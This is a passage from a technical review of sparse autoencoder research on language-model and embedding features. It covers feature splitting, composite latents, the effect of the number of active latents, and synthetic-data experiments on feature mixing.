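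A matching threshold of 0.7 is lenient, though. A latent halfway between A and B in a small dictionary could match a latent for A alone in a larger one and count as persistent, even though the larger dictionary has split the composite. Such cases may be rare. In a separate test, the team compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the latents matched. When they dropped every match that had a competing candidate, 25% to 57% still matched.

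Random variation between training runs limits how many latents we can expect to persist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. On the Gemini embeddings, Peng and colleagues found that 87% of latents matched between runs at width 4,096 and 54.5% at width 32,768. The 48.5% that persist at the larger width is not far below the 54.5% that retraining the same autoencoder would reproduce.

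### A parent that disappears and returns

The third prediction was that sufficiently large dictionaries have latents for both parents and children. The team tested it on three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that detected it best on half the data and tested that latent on the other half. Average accuracy was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of every hierarchy.

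For some parents, accuracy fell before it rose. The best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini dictionaries shows the pattern. The last four columns give the share of words with each beginning that activate it:

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

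At width 2,048, words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" mostly activate their own latents. The "ab" latent's direction is roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, so one active latent supplies both features. At width 131,072, the general latent covers nearly all of these words again.

The largest dictionaries were wider than the small ones and also had four times as many active latents. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

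This control supports the claim that a composite latent helps a TopK autoencoder only when the limit on active latents is too low. When the limit is high enough, a separate latent for "a" can stay active alongside the one for "ab".

The control leaves two gaps. The team retrained the dictionaries at widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 but not at 2,048, so they could have missed a dip between the tested widths. They also did not train a dictionary of 131,072 latents with only 32 active, so the extra active latents alone could explain why the parent returned.

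Using more active latents also had a drawback, since it lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table. With 128 active latents, a quarter of a 512-latent dictionary is active on each text, which is probably too many.

### Molecules

Peng and colleagues call a learned direction that mixes several features a molecule. Suppose that every input contains a pet, which is either a cat or a dog, and that all features have magnitude 1 and orthogonal directions. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available:

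| Latents | Directions, before rescaling | Active per input | Squared error | A latent for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0 | yes |

The latent for pets in general disappears when the dictionary has two latents and can return when it has three. But nothing in this example favours its return, because two latents already reconstruct every input exactly, with fewer active at once.

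The third latent becomes useful when magnitudes vary independently. Cat activations then fill part of the plane spanned by the "pet" and "cat" directions, and dog activations fill part of the plane spanned by "pet" and "dog". Exact reconstruction requires two latents in each plane. If there are only three latents, one must lie in both planes, so it must point along "pet", the only direction the planes share. Recovering the parent therefore requires that the dictionary have enough latents and that two can activate at once.

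To find molecules in trained dictionaries, the team used the latents of the widest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for the true features and wrote directions from smaller dictionaries as sums of these latents. One latent at width 4,096 responds to many uses of "transform". Its largest component is for the word itself (0.68), with smaller ones for the Transformers franchise (0.20), change (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and combinations of geometric transformations (0.06).

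The "transform" and "ab" latents are both molecules, but the co-occurrence argument applies much better to the "ab" latent. Every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a", so using one latent for both reduces L0 by one whenever such a word appears. Few texts are about both electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, so combining them in one latent reduces L0 very little. They more likely share a latent because the dictionary has too few latents.

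Related latents also became less similar in the widest dictionary. Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. This should happen if many of the narrower dictionary's latents contained a common "a" direction that got its own latent in the wider one. The number of active latents doubled between these widths, so this comparison doesn't separate the two causes either.

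When the widest dictionary is the standard, each of its latents counts as a single feature by definition, so the method cannot detect molecules there. One way to look for them would be to train a second autoencoder on that dictionary's directions, as Leask and colleagues did for GPT-2.

The results may also be specific to embedding models, which summarise whole texts, whereas most autoencoders for language models work on individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing token-level activations next. They suspect that a large published set of autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had too strong a sparsity penalty, because its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. They think these latents share a San Francisco direction that should have its own latent. Nobody has tested this by retraining with a weaker penalty.

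### Too few active latents

The dip control involved a few dictionaries with no known ground truth. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, studies the same shortage on synthetic data, where the ground truth is known. Its smallest example has five features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. One feature is correlated with the other four.

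A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then initialized another with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that dictionary, and the other four latents each gained a component of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative.

A larger example has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average and random correlations between them. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the resulting dictionary had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. The two researchers prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training can always reduce the error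 by mixing features.

These dictionaries have exactly as many latents as there are features, so the mixing isn't due to having too few latents. Each latent still mostly represents one feature but also covers part of what the missing active latents would have supplied, which differs from adding a latent for "A and B".

A dictionary that mixes features because it has too few active latents may keep mixing them even after it gets enough. When L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features.

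In synthetic data, the average similarity between latent directions was lowest at the true L0, so the researchers used it as a sign of mixing in real language models. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents were also most accurate at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

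The estimated L0 of 200 is rough, because the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values for one Gemma layer. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. In another Gemma dictionary, some latents seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

### Neither recovery nor merging

L1 training can also fail by leaving too many latents active. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, set out to map when an autoencoder recovers features and when it merges them. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight present at a time and magnitudes between 1 and 2. In some settings, up to half of the features were children that occurred only with their parents.

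The main experiment had 200 training runs with an L1 penalty, covering ten of the 165 planned combinations of penalty, width and share of nested pairs. Another 3,300 runs covered all 165 combinations with a faster training method. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A merge required a latent very close to a weighted sum of two features and clearly different from both.

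None of the 3,500 runs recovered all the features, and none produced a merge. In what Plascencia calls the diffuse phase, reconstruction was almost perfect, but the latents mostly matched neither single features nor pairs. In the main runs, the typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the length of training in one setting barely changed this, and nesting had almost no effect. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped more, but only raised the share of features with their own latent from 0.1% to 3.6%.

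On an average input, these dictionaries had 75 to 125 active latents, while the data contained only four to eight features. The count includes extremely weak activations, so it may exaggerate the density. A stronger L1 penalty does not always lower L0. At width 256, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the share of active latents from 30% to 48% while shrinking their magnitudes.

For two nested features, an earlier proof shows that the best dictionary under L1 has one latent for the parent and one for parent and child together. The experiment shows that trained autoencoders need not reach that kind of optimum. It gives only limited evidence about stronger penalties, though. Even at the highest penalty, merging one nested pair of orthogonal features would reduce the average loss by only about

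$$0.01 \times 0.59 \times 1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00001$$

where 1.5 is the average magnitude and 1/1,024 is how often the child occurs. An incentive this small may have had little influence on training. All the runs also used the same 256 feature directions, so another draw could give different results.

### Why a penalty and a limit can lead to different dictionaries

The earlier choice between giving a free slot to "A and B" and giving it to a feature C without a latent shows why the two training methods can diverge. For orthogonal features of magnitude 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for the L1 penalty, the average savings are:

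| Training objective | Slot for "A and B" | Slot for C |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $0.107\,p_{AB}$ | $0.81\,p_C$ |
| Limit that covers every feature present | 0 | $p_C$ |
| Limit that is too low | up to $p_{AB}$ | up to $p_C$ |

Under the L1 penalty, composites fill more of the dictionary's slots as $p_C$ falls with increasing width. This moves the dictionary towards Dorrell's limit of one active latent per input.

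Under a sufficient limit, C gets the slot however rare it is, and the dictionary keeps adding features. A low limit brings composites back.

The sufficient number of active latents rises with width, because a wider dictionary has latents for more of the features on each input. The earlier frequency estimates imply that this number grows by a factor of 1.4 to 3 when the width grows 32-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the limit fourfold as they widened their dictionaries from 4,096 to 131,072 latents. The fixed penalty used by Leask and colleagues left L0 almost unchanged over a 32-fold range. This difference could explain why Peng and colleagues saw mixtures dissolve in larger dictionaries while Leask and colleagues saw combinations. The teams also studied different kinds of activation, so only a comparison on the same model could confirm this explanation.

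A penalty does not always cause endless splitting. *Sparse but Wrong* used JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data, and L0 stayed near the correct value of 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths. Magnitudes varied independently in that data, which weakens the L0 incentive for composites but not the L1 incentive for them.

A sufficient limit does not guarantee a factored dictionary either, because it gives no reason to separate two features that always occur in a fixed ratio.

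Trained dictionaries differ in how often a specific latent is active alongside a more general one. Dorrell found no strictly nested pairs among the latents tested in an L1 autoencoder. In the widest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs using a looser test, which requires the general latent to be active on roughly 70% or more of the specific latent's inputs. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. Keeping the "food" latent active on every text about hash browns increases the penalty under L1, but adds no penalty when there is room for 128 active latents.
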